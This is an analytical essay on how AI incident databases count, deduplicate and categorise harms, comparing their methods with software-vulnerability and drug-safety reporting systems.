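A long disinformation campaign has no clear start and no clear division into parts. The AIID recorded Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine as one incident (602) and the use of generative AI by Kremlin-linked groups in Latin America as another (585). It also recorded a single deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, separately as Incident 755. Paeth and colleagues explain that the deepfake had enough coverage of its own to support a record, whereas journalists often describe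 such campaigns as a whole, without detailing individual fakes.

The number of records therefore depends partly on how journalists work. Suppose a campaign produces 200 fake videos. If one newspaper exposes the whole operation in one investigation, the AIID would probably open one record. If fact-checkers in 20 countries each debunk a different video over several months, and nobody shows that the videos share a source, the AIID could open 20. In either case, AIM would tend to produce a new entry for each burst of coverage. An investigation good enough to prove who was behind all the videos could make the problem look smaller in the AIID.

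### One set of harms, three trends

An invented example shows how much the counts produced by these rules can differ. Ten AI systems cause 40 harmful occurrences in the first year and 120 in the second. Each system fails in only one way, and all ten cause some harm in both years. Each occurrence produces an average of 1.5 separate clusters of news articles in the first year and two in the second, because more of the second year's cases lead to lawsuits and follow-up stories.

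| Rule | Year one | Year two | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record per occurrence | 40 | 120 | Tripled |
| One record per system and mechanism in each year | 10 | 10 | No change |
| One record per news cluster | 60 | 240 | Quadrupled |

All three rows are correct counts of something. The number of records equals the number of occurrences multiplied by the average number of records per occurrence. Under the news-cluster rule, occurrences tripled and clusters per occurrence grew by a third, so the number of records quadrupled (3 × 1⅓ = 4). If the number of occurrences had stayed at 40, the number of records under this rule would still have risen from 60 to 80.

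The count per system measures how many separate faults need repair, but it gives little information about victims. If the developers repaired five of the ten systems and the other five caused all 120 occurrences in the second year, this count would fall by half while the harm tripled. A tracker that kept one lasting record for each system, dated by the first harm, would show ten new incidents in the first year and none in the second.

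No real tracker follows any of these rules exactly. The AIID mixes the first two, since it records many crashes separately but combines long episodes and variants. AIM is closest to the third, though its merging step removes some repeats.

### What happened to the count of chatbot self-harm cases

The same problem arose in practice when Mengesha and colleagues searched both trackers in 2024 and 2025 for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm. For the AIID, they used a language model to find matching records and estimate how many harms each one contained. AIM does not allow bulk downloads, so they collected its entries in batches of up to 100, ran a similar search, and then removed duplicates and general stories.

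| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID records about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Estimated harms inside the matching AIID records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| Individual AIM cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

Two records account for almost all of the large rise in estimated harms. One is based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. Counting them as two incidents hides their scale, but the larger figures are also doubtful because a user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts has not necessarily received a harmful reply. The upper estimate is also 11 times the lower one, so it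 is a rough guess based on two documents and does not measure what happened to people.

Besides the six records about individual people, the AIID matches included three reports of safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful replies, and a record based on a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a platform for talking to AI characters. A reader who saw only "12 incidents" might wrongly assume that each one was about a different person.

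After cleaning, AIM's 77 entries came down to three cases involving four harmed people. Someone reading the raw entries would conclude that the problem had grown nearly tenfold in a year. The cleaned count of individual cases tripled in both trackers, which is somewhat reassuring, but one more case in 2024 would have halved AIM's growth to 1.5 times. Mengesha and colleagues' separate estimate of all such conversations rose only about 1.7 times. The individual cases show that the harm is real and what it looks like, but they are too few to show how fast it is growing.

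### Merging three trackers into one

Researchers who combine trackers have to decide again what counts as one incident. Allmendinger and colleagues did this for the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, reaching a total of 9,001 incidents, and published the instructions they gave their language models. They first joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. After screening AIM's entries, they grouped records that were dated within 45 days of each other and used similar words. Their similarity measure gave more weight to unusual words, so a shared surname would count for more than a shared mention of "chatbot".

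A language model then divided each cluster into incidents. It was instructed to join records about the same occurrence, about one continuous episode involving the same system and organisation, or about a response to either. It was instructed not to join separate occurrences of the same kind, articles about general trends, or similar harms by different organisations. The human editors of the AIID and AIAAIC had already judged their own records to be distinct, so the model could not merge two of those records at this stage. A further check compared likely duplicates among them in pairs. If the model classified a pair as the same incident, it classified the pair twice more without access to its first answer, and the majority of the three answers determined the result.

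When in doubt, the model had to keep records separate. Allmendinger and colleagues reasoned that a wrong merge makes an incident disappear, while a missed merge only leaves a duplicate. The rule suits their study, which compared individual incidents with companies' financial filings and could not have examined an incident lost in a merge, but it tends to inflate the count. The 9,001 incidents probably include some duplicates, particularly among the 6,129 found only in AIM. For example, a lawsuit filed a year after a death falls outside the 45-day limit and may share no article with the original story, so it could be counted as a second incident.

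Researchers could test how much this matters by running the same procedure twice, once keeping possible duplicates separate and once merging them, and publishing both totals. Totals of 9,000 and 8,800 would suggest that the choice makes little difference. If merging cut the total from 9,000 to 6,000, a claim that incidents rose 20% from one year to the next would need much more support.

### How software security and medicine count

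The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) determine whether related problems on the CVE list of software flaws share one identifier or get separate ones. The rules bind the organisations that assign the identifiers. The central test is whether two problems could be fixed independently, in which case they should normally get separate identifiers. If one error occurs only because of another, as when a miscalculated number causes a program to write past the end of its memory, the two count as a single flaw.

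The number of identifiers also depends on whether products share code. If five products contain the same faulty component, they share one identifier, but similar mistakes in code written separately get one each. When several products are vulnerable because of how they use a common specification, each gets its own identifier if a secure way of using it exists, because each developer could have avoided the mistake. Otherwise the flaw is in the specification itself and gets a single identifier.

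The program also has defaults for doubtful cases. An organisation that cannot tell whether two problems can be fixed independently should assign one identifier, but if it cannot tell whether two products share code, it should assign two. The organisation may later merge or split identifiers, and after a merge it must formally reject the redundant ones.

CVE-style counting doesn't measure harm, because a flaw gets one identifier whether criminals use it to break into a thousand companies or nobody ever exploits it. In the invented example above, this method would give a count close to ten, the number of systems. The count might be lower, because if four of the ten products failed through a component they shared, there would be only seven flaws.

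Drug-safety databases count patients' cases instead. A valid case report needs an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected product and at least one adverse event. If a patient develops a rash, a fever and liver failure after taking a drug, the database holds one case with three events, and coders give each event its own term from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary. An analyst can count one case or three events, as long as the chart makes clear which. A statement that "some patients had seizures" is not a valid case, because it does not identify anyone. The same rule would have excluded the general stories about chatbots and suicide from the count of individual cases.

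Duplicate reports are also a serious problem in medicine. A doctor, the patient and the manufacturer may all report the same drug reaction, and the manufacturer may send several updates. An update carries the same case number as the original, so an analyst can keep the latest version and discard the others. When duplicates have different case numbers, software looks for pairs of reports with matching details, such as the patient's age and sex, the drug, the reaction and the dates.

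The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the World Health Organization's global database of suspected drug reactions, uses a statistical score to find duplicate reports. A match on a rare detail raises the score more than a match on a common one, and contradictory details lower it. Two reports about women who took paracetamol may well concern different women, but two reports with the same date of birth, the same rare drug and the same day of onset probably concern one person. The method can still make mistakes when different patients have very similar records, for example after a vaccination campaign in which many people of the same age received the same vaccine on the same day. Driver-assistance crashes can be hard to tell apart in much the same way.

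### What AI trackers could copy

AI trackers could adopt the written defaults with very little effort. AIM, for example, could publish the test its model uses to decide whether two events are the same, and what the model should do in unclear cases. Trackers could also label the links between records more precisely. If the AIID marked Incident 755 as part of a larger campaign rather than just related to it, an analyst could count either campaigns or individual deepfakes without counting anything twice.

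Existing identifiers would make some duplicates easy to catch. Court cases have docket numbers, many crashes have official report numbers, and later coverage often mentions the victim's name or the date of the original event. AIM could search for these in every new cluster, however late it appears. This would help most with lawsuits, which are a major source of repeated entries. It would help less with private victims whose names the press withholds, and hardly at all with a scam that thousands of people experienced in the same week.

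The CVE's tests would be harder to apply to AI incidents. News reports rarely reveal whether two companies' chatbots run on the same underlying model, or whether the fault lay in that model or in each company's own instructions to it. The developers may know, but even they may struggle to say whether two faults can be fixed independently. A programmer can often repair one line of code without changing the rest, whereas retraining a language model to stop it giving dangerous medical advice may also change how it responds to a question about suicide. To count faults in AI systems the way the CVE counts flaws in software, companies would have to disclose this information, and we would need a better understanding of what a single fault in a model is.

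Separating cases from events, as drug safety does, is more practical. Each AI record could state how many occurrences it covers and how many people they harmed, as a range with a source, so that analysts would not have to estimate these numbers later with a language model. The Dutch parking entry could list "more than 500,000 fines a year", because the regulator published a figure. Many records would have to list the range as "unknown", and a chart should show those separately instead of counting each as one occurrence.

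## What the categories describe: harm, victim, sector and severity

After an incident enters a tracker, an editor or a language model labels the kind of harm and often the victim, sector and severity. Most charts of AI incidents show counts of these labels. The main labelling schemes describe different aspects of an incident, so the same fatal crash can be labelled as a death under one scheme and as a lack of robustness under another.

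### Four schemes

The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, divide harm into two kinds. Tangible harm is material harm that other people can verify, such as an injury, lost money or a damaged car. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy, may have visible consequences, but nobody can observe the harm itself. They separate the two because people agree more readily about tangible harm, such as a broken arm, than about intangible harm, such as distress.

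The version of the taxonomy made for the AIID has three levels of tangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate them with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light. The failure is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near-miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and an issue if the junction is empty. The fault is the same each time, so the level depends partly on luck and is a poor guide to how dangerous the fault is.

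For intangible harm, the AIID version has only three categories: detrimental content such as misinformation, different treatment because of a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. It does not separate intangible harm that occurred from harm that might occur, because news reports rarely give enough detail to tell them apart. Other fields cover the sector, the number of deaths and injuries, the involvement of children and the characteristic behind any discrimination. The taxonomy excludes simple formulas. For example, Hoffmann and Frase do not count as AI a kidney-function equation that American hospitals used for decades and that underestimated the risk to Black patients. AIAAIC also covers algorithms and automation, so it could include this case.

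The MIT domain taxonomy began as a way to organise predictions about AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Mylius (2025) points out in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that these are types of risk rather than harm, so the taxonomy has no category for death, financial loss or damaged property. The MIT tracker therefore rates the severity of harm on a separate scale.

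More than 25 volunteers developed AIAAIC's harms taxonomy and tested it on 39 incidents from the repository. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* lists nine types of harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. It divides these into 69 specific harms. Labellers list every harm they find and mark each one "actual" if the sources explicitly state that it happened, or "potential" if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely.

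AIM's metadata include the type of harm, its severity, the affected stakeholders, the industry and the country. According to the OECD, the language model that summarises each event also fills in these fields when the event enters AIM. If a crash victim dies in hospital two weeks later, the record may still describe an injury.

### Three cases under four schemes

The table applies the schemes to three cases that Hoffmann and Frase mention. In 2018 a prototype Uber robotaxi killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In 2019 fraudsters used a cloned voice to steal several hundred thousand dollars from a British firm. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had ranked women lower than men. The labels are interpretations of the published definitions, not the trackers' own entries.

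| Scheme | Robotaxi collision | Voice-clone fraud | Discriminatory hiring screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, AIID version | Tangible harm event: physical harm, one death | Tangible harm event: financial loss; also detrimental content | Different treatment by sex; possibly a rights violation |
| MIT domain taxonomy | System safety: lack of capability or robustness | Malicious actors: fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Discrimination and toxicity: unfair discrimination |
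| AIAAIC harms taxonomy | Physical | Financial; autonomy, for the impersonated executive | Human rights; financial, for women who lost a chance of a job |
| AIM metadata | Harm to health; a pedestrian; vehicles; United States | Harm to property; a business; finance; United Kingdom | Rights violation; workers or women; business services; United States |

The CSET fields include a count of deaths, so an analyst can use them to find out how many people self-driving cars have killed. The MIT domains can't be used for this, but they separate accidents from deliberate misuse, which a list of harms would mix together. AIAAIC's autonomy category includes control over one's own identity, so it can show that the fraud had a second victim, the executive whose voice the criminals copied. AIM's stakeholder field lets a reader search for a group such as workers in any kind of incident, while CSET's fields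 for victims mostly concern children and discrimination.

None of this would be enough to add up the money people have lost to voice-clone fraud. Hoffmann and Frase suggest that users of their framework record the size of a financial loss, but the AIID version has numeric fields only for deaths and injuries.

The hiring case also shows how a rule about victims can affect the type of harm recorded. CSET's definition of financial loss includes being unable to get something of monetary value, which seems to cover a woman who missed out on a job. But tangible harm requires a specific victim whom somebody could in principle identify. If the reports describe women only as a group, the case counts as intangible. A chart of tangible harm would then leave out much of the discrimination that costs people wages.

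### Harms and victims without a field

A pattern is hard to find if no field records it. The AIID version of the CSET taxonomy has no category for psychological harm or invasion of privacy. Hoffmann and Frase were aware of both, but they chose categories that were common in the AIID, of interest to policymakers and relatively easy to assess. The false note about Rebecca Green's drug use would probably count as misinformation, and no harm category would record her distress. If a thousand patients had the same experience, a chart of these categories would show a surge in misinformation but not the psychological harm.

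The same problem applies to groups of victims. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched AIM and the AIID in August 2024 for incidents affecting workers. In AIM, Ledford selected the stakeholder category "workers", limited the search to the United States from January 2023 onwards, and got 600 incidents.

The AIID had no such filter, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents and searched the articles for terms such as "firing", "hiring" and "workplace". The searches returned about 126 incidents, of which Ledford judged 57 to be about AI's effects on labour. The term "scheduling" returned only six incidents, all relevant, while "compensation" returned 33, of which 22 were about something else, such as payments to consumers. The searches would have missed articles that described harm to workers without using these terms, so 57 may be too low.

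The two results do not show that AIM contains ten times as much harm to workers. AIM is much larger than AIID. It also labelled 35% of the 600 incidents as future threats, and removing these would leave about 390, whereas Ledford had already excluded speculative harms from the AIID set. AIM's category also included people who build AI, such as engineers under pressure at work, while Ledford left out the internal management of AI companies. AIM has since changed its labelling method, so the same search might give a different number today.

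The stakeholder field also affects which workers seem to be at risk. AIM's worker incidents were concentrated in arts, entertainment and recreation, often in disputes about copyright or the use of a performer's likeness. Of the worker incidents in that sector, 70% were future threats. Ledford's AIID set covered creative work too, but also warehouses, recruitment, dismissals and automated shift schedules. An official who relied on AIM's filter might therefore prioritise actors and musicians. That could be a mistake, since Ledford suspects that news coverage makes entertainment look more affected than it is.

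Even a detailed field can leave workers out. CSET has a field for the task an AI system performs, and Ledford considers how it would describe a chatbot that replaces the staff of an eating disorder helpline. The entry in that field would be "chatbot". A labeller could record harm to the callers, but the employees who lost their jobs, and the emotional work they did, would not appear.

A stakeholder field is probably worth adding to the AIID, because without one every researcher has to repeat this kind of search and make new judgements about what to include. The instructions would need to specify whether job applicants, freelancers and AI developers count as workers. The field should also be part of the bulk download. In 2024, AIM's stakeholder labels were available only through its website.

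### Several labels on one record

AIAAIC lets labellers attach several harms to one incident. In the table above, its row has five labels for three incidents, and two of the labels are financial. Financial harm is therefore present in 67% of the incidents but makes up 40% of the labels. A chart that does not say which percentage it uses could easily mislead, and anyone who added up its bars would count five incidents instead of three.

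Extra labels, like repeated news clusters in AIM, can create a rising trend without any new incidents. This could happen if articles became more detailed and labellers found more harms in each one.

Some categories are also likely to appear together. AIAAIC includes "personal health deterioration" under physical harm and "damage to public health" under societal harm. If one person falls ill, only the first applies, but if thousands do, both probably apply. The extra label is reasonable, but an analyst who counts labels would see one more kind of harm without learning that thousands of people fell ill.

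The MIT taxonomy seems to avoid double counting by giving each record one main domain. On the AI Incident Database's page for the taxonomy, the counts in each of three other fields sum to 988 incidents. The five largest domains account for 948: malicious actors (283), system safety (261), discrimination and toxicity (219), misinformation (109), and privacy and security (76). If each record has one domain, only 40 incidents remain for human-computer interaction and socioeconomic and environmental harms combined.

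More than 4% of AI incidents may involve such harms, because each incident gets only one label. If someone trusts a chatbot too much and follows its false medical advice, the case could be labelled as overreliance, which belongs to human-computer interaction, or as misinformation. The smaller domains may be small partly because labellers usually choose the other domain when a case fits two. Allowing a second label would make the totals harder to add up, but it would show how often cases overlap in this way.

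Category names can also mislead. The category "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", which has 193 incidents, covers plagiarism and the creation of humiliating or sexual images as well as financial crimes. A bank that used this figure to estimate its exposure to AI fraud would overestimate it.

### Severity scales

The MIT tracker's severity scale fills some of the gaps in its domains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page lists 13 harm categories, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten are based on CSET's categories, and the tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

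The "negligible" rating includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. The Uber crash would therefore be rated negligible for privacy, as would most other car crashes. A chart of negligible privacy harms would mainly show incidents unrelated to privacy.

The levels are ranks, so a rating of 4 is worse than a rating of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Mylius also warns that the same level does not mean the same amount of harm in different categories. Adding up an incident's ratings, or averaging them across a year, would treat a level of property damage as equal to the same level of physical injury, with no basis in the scale for doing so.

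A count of severe incidents also depends on which ratings an analyst includes. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses an MIT data file with 44,940 ratings for 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 ratings, which cover the direct, indirect and inferred severity of ten types of harm. In the Uber case, the pedestrian's death is a direct harm, while the company's later losses might be indirect. Counting an incident as severe when any of its 30 ratings is high gives a higher total than using only the ten direct ratings.

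A larger problem is that the scale rates one incident at a time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the scale therefore does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. Suppose 10,000 firms each replace three employees with a chatbot. Few of these decisions would make the news, and the scale would probably rate each one as minor. Together they would eliminate 30,000 jobs, but a chart of severe incidents would not show this loss. Adding up the ratings would not help, because no number of minor ratings equals a catastrophic one.

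However, the scale can capture accumulated harm if one record covers all of it. A single wrongful Dutch parking fine would be rated negligible, but a record covering a whole year of them might well get a high rating. Such a record was possible because a regulator had added up the fines and journalists had reported the total. There may be no such total for jobs that disappear a few at a time in thousands of firms.

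If records also included the number of people each incident harmed, the severity rating could describe only how badly each person suffered. The parking case would then have low severity and very wide spread, while the Uber crash would have high severity and very narrow spread. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add both severity and spread to their framework. These additions would still miss harms that are never recorded, for which employment statistics are a better source.

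### Charts based on part of a database

Many AIID records have no labels from any given taxonomy. In 2024, when the database had more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues reported that 214 (at most 29%) had CSET labels and 188 (at most 25%) had labels from the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which describes technical causes. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues noted that no taxonomy covered the whole database.

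The AIID's 988 incidents with MIT labels are about 68% of the 1,460 it held in the first half of 2026. If nobody has added CSET labels since 2024, the 214 incidents that have them are now only about 15% of the database. The MIT tracker's website has labels for 1,600 incidents, so two charts that use the same taxonomy can have very different totals.

The unlabelled third probably consists mostly of recent incidents. In April 2025 Mylius reported labelling the full AIID dataset. If the dataset grew steadily between August 2024 and early 2026, it held roughly 1,000 incidents at that point, so the 988 labels on the AIID's page may well date from then. A chart of those labels by year would make it look as if AI incidents almost stopped after early 2025, and would leave out most of the recent cases involving AI agents.

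If the 214 incidents with CSET labels were a random sample of the 1,460, they would usually give the share of any category to within about six or seven percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether discrimination accounted for 10% or 30% of incidents. But the subset cannot be random if nobody has labelled the newer incidents, and labelling more of the old ones would not remove the bias.

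A taxonomy's purpose can also bias which incidents get labelled. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy describes technical failures, and Paeth and colleagues say that it need not apply when AI causes harm without a technical failure, as when a criminal uses a deepfake tool that works as intended. Malicious use is the largest MIT domain, with 29% of the labelled incidents. Someone who charted only the incidents with failure-cause labels could therefore miss much of this group and conclude that AI harm comes mostly from faulty engineering.

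The AIID could correct much of this without labelling every incident. A random sample of 300 labelled incidents, with extra cases from the most recent year, would support better estimates than 988 labels that stop in 2025. The simplest improvement to existing charts is to show the number of unlabelled incidents next to the labelled ones for each year, so that readers can see where labels are missing.

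## How fine the categories are

The number of categories in a taxonomy can create or hide a pattern even when every label is correct. Drug-safety researchers have studied this effect the most, because they search millions of reports for harms that nobody has yet linked to a drug.

### MedDRA's five levels

Doctors describe the same problem in many ways. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* gives the example of drug trial investigators who write "L hip pain" and "painful right hip". Coders give both the same standard term from MedDRA, the dictionary that regulators and drug companies share. MedDRA arranges its terms in five levels. The table shows how many terms each level had in the March 2021 version, according to *Propensity-Score-Matched Evaluation of Adverse Events Affecting Recovery after COVID-19 Vaccination*. It also follows one disease up through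 the levels, as *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* does.

| Level | Terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | 83,291 | Different wordings for hepatitis B |
| Preferred term | 24,820 | Hepatitis B |
| High level term | 1,737 | Hepatic viral infections |
| High level group term | 337 | Hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders |
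| System organ class | 27 | Hepatobiliary disorders |

Most analysts work with preferred terms. A preferred term can belong to more than one organ class. Hepatitis B, for example, is both a liver disease and an infection. But each term has one primary class, and analysts often count it only there to avoid counting it twice.

The hierarchy still splits some conditions across categories. The International Society of Pharmacovigilance (ISoP, 2017) points out that MedDRA classes "hypoglycaemia" as a metabolic disorder but a fall in blood glucose as a laboratory investigation. A chart by organ class would therefore divide patients with low blood sugar according to whether the doctor recorded a diagnosis or a test result. ISoP also gives the example of DRESS, a severe drug reaction that can combine a rash, a fever and organ damage. The signal is weaker if doctors report each symptom separately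 than if they report DRESS.

Standardised MedDRA queries group scattered terms by medical condition. Each query lists about 50 to 200 terms, according to *Patterns of use and impact of standardised MedDRA query analyses*, and these can come from several organ classes. The query for anaphylactic reactions, for instance, can include symptoms of the skin, lungs and heart. Many queries have a narrow version, with terms that almost certainly indicate the condition, and a broad version that finds more cases but also more irrelevant ones.

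### How merging can hide or reveal a signal

Analysts often look for signals with the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It compares how large a share of one drug's reports mention an event with the share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports about the drug that mention the event, and *b* is the number that do not. *c* and *d* are the same counts, respectively, for all other drugs. A PRR of 1 means that the event is as common in the drug's reports as in the others. The calculation does not require the number of people who took the drug, which is usually unknown.

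A common rule flags a drug and an event for investigation if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. If they were unrelated, chance would produce a value of 4 or more slightly less than 5% of the time.

In the invented example below, a drug has 1,000 reports and all other drugs have 99,000.

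| Category | Drug | All others | PRR | Chi-squared | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatic failure | 12 | 300 | 4.0 | 26 | Yes |
| All liver terms | 60 | 5,700 | 1.0 | 0.1 | No |
| One of four near-synonyms | 2 | 50 | 4.0 | 4.3 | No, too few cases |
| All four near-synonyms | 8 | 200 | 4.0 | 17 | Yes |

If the drug had no connection with liver failure, it would have about three reports of it, so about nine of the 12 reports are extra. Across all liver terms, about 58 reports would be normal, and a difference of nine would not stand out. In this example, the drug also has slightly fewer reports of milder liver problems than average, which cancels most of the excess. The signal would disappear even without this, because if milder problems were as common in its reports as in those of other drugs, the PRR for all liver terms would be about 1.15.

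The near-synonyms show the opposite effect. MedDRA has separate terms for infectious hepatitis and viral hepatitis, and doctors may choose between such terms more or less at random. If four such terms have two reports each, none has enough to pass the rule. Merging them leaves the PRR at 4.0 but raises the count to eight, which is enough if the reports concern eight different patients.

Merging categories therefore helps when the drug affects them all in the same way, but hurts when it affects only one. An analyst looking for an unknown harm does not yet know which categories the drug affects, so deciding whether to merge them is difficult.

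The level of the categories matters less for strong effects. *A pharmacovigilance study of etoposide in the FDA adverse event reporting system* examined a chemotherapy drug that damages bone marrow. Febrile neutropenia (a fever with too few white blood cells) had 874 reports and a PRR of about 29, while bone marrow failure and a general term for blood toxicity had PRRs of 22 and 23. Almost any sensible grouping of these terms would reveal the problem. The level matters most for rare harms and weak links, which doctors are also least likely to notice without statistics.

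### Does grouping work in practice?

Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (2009), in *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*, compared preferred terms, high level terms and standardised queries. They searched the FDA's reports from 2001 to 2005 for signals about 26 drugs, using three statistical methods, including the PRR, and checked the signals against a list of documented drug effects. They were mainly interested in signals for effects that were missing from a drug's original US prescribing information but had some support in published research, because regulators could have learned something new from such signals. With all three methods, the share of these signals was lowest for preferred terms, higher for high level terms and highest for standardised queries.

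This favours broader groups, but part of the gain may come from how Pearson and colleagues measured it, because a group of 100 terms has more chances than a single term to match something in the published research. An analyst also cannot tell from a group's signal which harm is responsible, so somebody still has to examine the individual terms.

A European project called PROTECT examined whether broader groups of terms would have revealed known drug risks sooner. The Innovative Medicines Initiative's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) describes no overall benefit from high level terms or standardised queries over single preferred terms. Detection was slightly faster when researchers merged only terms with closely related clinical meanings. In tests described in *How to interact with medical terminologies?*, grouping produced more signals but not necessarily earlier ones, possibly because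 the groups contained too many terms.

The two main results are compatible because one concerns the quality of the signals and the other their timing. For a regulator who wants early warnings, PROTECT's question is probably more useful. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) accordingly describes preferred terms as a good choice for routine screening, but allows analysts to merge terms that are effectively synonyms. Two terms count as synonyms if somebody reporting a single patient, without a specialist's evaluation, might not know which to use. This test is practical because it depends on what the reporter can tell apart, so terms with different definitions can still count as synonyms.

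### Half of AI incidents or a quarter

Allmendinger and colleagues' study of company filings shows how much the level of categorisation can matter for AI. They checked whether companies had told investors about a type of AI risk before an incident of that type, or in the next regular filing afterwards. They labelled 1,901 incidents and the companies' filings with the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, and counted a risk as disclosed if a filing mentioned the incident's subdomain. They then repeated the comparison using the taxonomy's seven domains, and once more counting any mention of AI harm as disclosure.

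| Categories | Never disclosed, all incidents | System failures | Social harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 subdomains | 950 (50%) | 33% | 98% |
| Seven domains | 804 (42%) | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 485 (26%) | 20% | 33% |

"System failures" are cases where a system breaks down, makes errors or is attacked. "Social harms" include disinformation, damage to the information people rely on, and concentration of power.

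A filing that matches an incident's subdomain also matches its domain, so merging categories can turn undisclosed incidents into disclosed ones and can only lower the figures in the first column. The lowest possible figure is 26%, because those 485 incidents involve companies whose filings mentioned no AI harm at all. Whether the other 465 of the original 950 cases count as undisclosed depends on the taxonomy.

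Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that their finding survives. They are right about its direction, since companies leave out social harms more often than system failures at every level, but the gap shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25 and then to 13. Most of the first drop occurs because the seven domains combine social harms with risks that companies often mention. For example, a warning that a chatbot may give inaccurate answers would count as disclosing damage to the whole information ecosystem, because both belong to the misinformation domain. The 24 subdomains separate these risks, so they suit this question better. But the claim that companies almost never disclose social harms depends on using the subdomains, and would be false with the seven domains.

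Finer matching would increase the share of incidents counted as undisclosed. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 94 of the incidents that counted as disclosed both before and after. In 89, the filing described the kind of harm that occurred, but only about half described it for the same kind of system or use. For instance, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure of the risk that Bing Chat would make things up. If only specific warnings counted, and the sample is typical, roughly 70% of the 1,901 incidents would be undisclosed. The undisclosed share therefore ranges from about a quarter to more than two-thirds, depending on how closely a warning has to match the incident.

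Such a study should report its headline figure together with the number of categories used. The 26% figure is the right one for judging whether investors have heard of AI risk at all, but 50% or more is the right figure for judging whether investors could have anticipated the particular kind of harm.

### How specific a label should be

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of software weakness, deals with this problem by marking how abstract each entry is, using four main levels. A pillar is the broadest, such as failing to control a resource properly while a program uses it. A class is narrower but still general, such as letting a program act outside the bounds of a block of memory. A base weakness is specific enough to suggest how to detect or prevent it, such as writing past the end of the block. A variant concerns a particular technology or situation, such as writing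 past the end of a block in the part of memory called the stack.

MITRE, which maintains the list, advises people labelling a real flaw to choose a base or variant where possible. It discourages using pillars and many classes, including the class for memory bounds, which people often choose when a more specific entry would fit. A chart based on that class would mix flaws that let an attacker read secret data with flaws that let an attacker take over the machine, so a developer would learn little from it about which checks to add.

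AI trackers could use the same principle, but they usually have less evidence. A software engineer can read the faulty code, while somebody labelling an AI incident may have only a newspaper article. If the article says that a car "failed to see" a cyclist, labelling the cause as a faulty sensor would be a guess. The best rule is probably to choose the most specific category that the sources support, even if that is only the broader one. The MIT and AIAAIC taxonomies both have the two levels this requires.

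Analysts can always merge fine labels later, but they have to reread the sources to split coarse ones, which is a strong reason to record more detail than most charts will show. However, finer labels require labellers to make harder choices, and some of the distinctions may be meaningless. The European Medicines Agency's test for synonyms would help to identify these. If a labeller working from an ordinary news article could not reliably decide between two categories, an analyst should merge them before looking for trends.

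Analysts should also choose the level of detail before they see the results. There are seven domains, 24 subdomains and many ways to combine them, so an analyst who tries enough groupings will eventually find one that shows a surge. The European Medicines Agency recommends that drug-safety teams specify in advance, as far as possible, how they will decide which signals to investigate, and the same advice applies to charts of AI harm.

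### The "other" category

A taxonomy needs a category for cases that fit nowhere else, and those cases may have little in common. MedDRA labels such groups NEC ("not elsewhere classified"). *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* describes one for digestive symptoms that contains abdominal discomfort, difficulty chewing and hiccups. An analyst studying abdominal pain would want to include abdominal discomfort, but using the whole group would also include difficulty chewing and hiccups.

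In AI, the residual category can quickly become the largest. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy based on technical methods and designed before transformers (the type of neural network behind modern language models) would now place most incidents under "other". A chart based on it would show a single rising bar, hiding the most important changes. They also ask whether a taxonomy can cover every incident without its categories becoming too coarse to be informative. A large "other" category makes it easy to cover every incident, but this has little value if half of the records end up there.

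"Other" can also mean that the labeller understood the incident but found no suitable category, or that the article was too vague to classify. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds weakness types to CVE records, has separate labels for these two situations. AI trackers should do the same, because many incidents without a suitable category suggest that the taxonomy needs a new one, while many vague articles suggest that the trackers need better sources.

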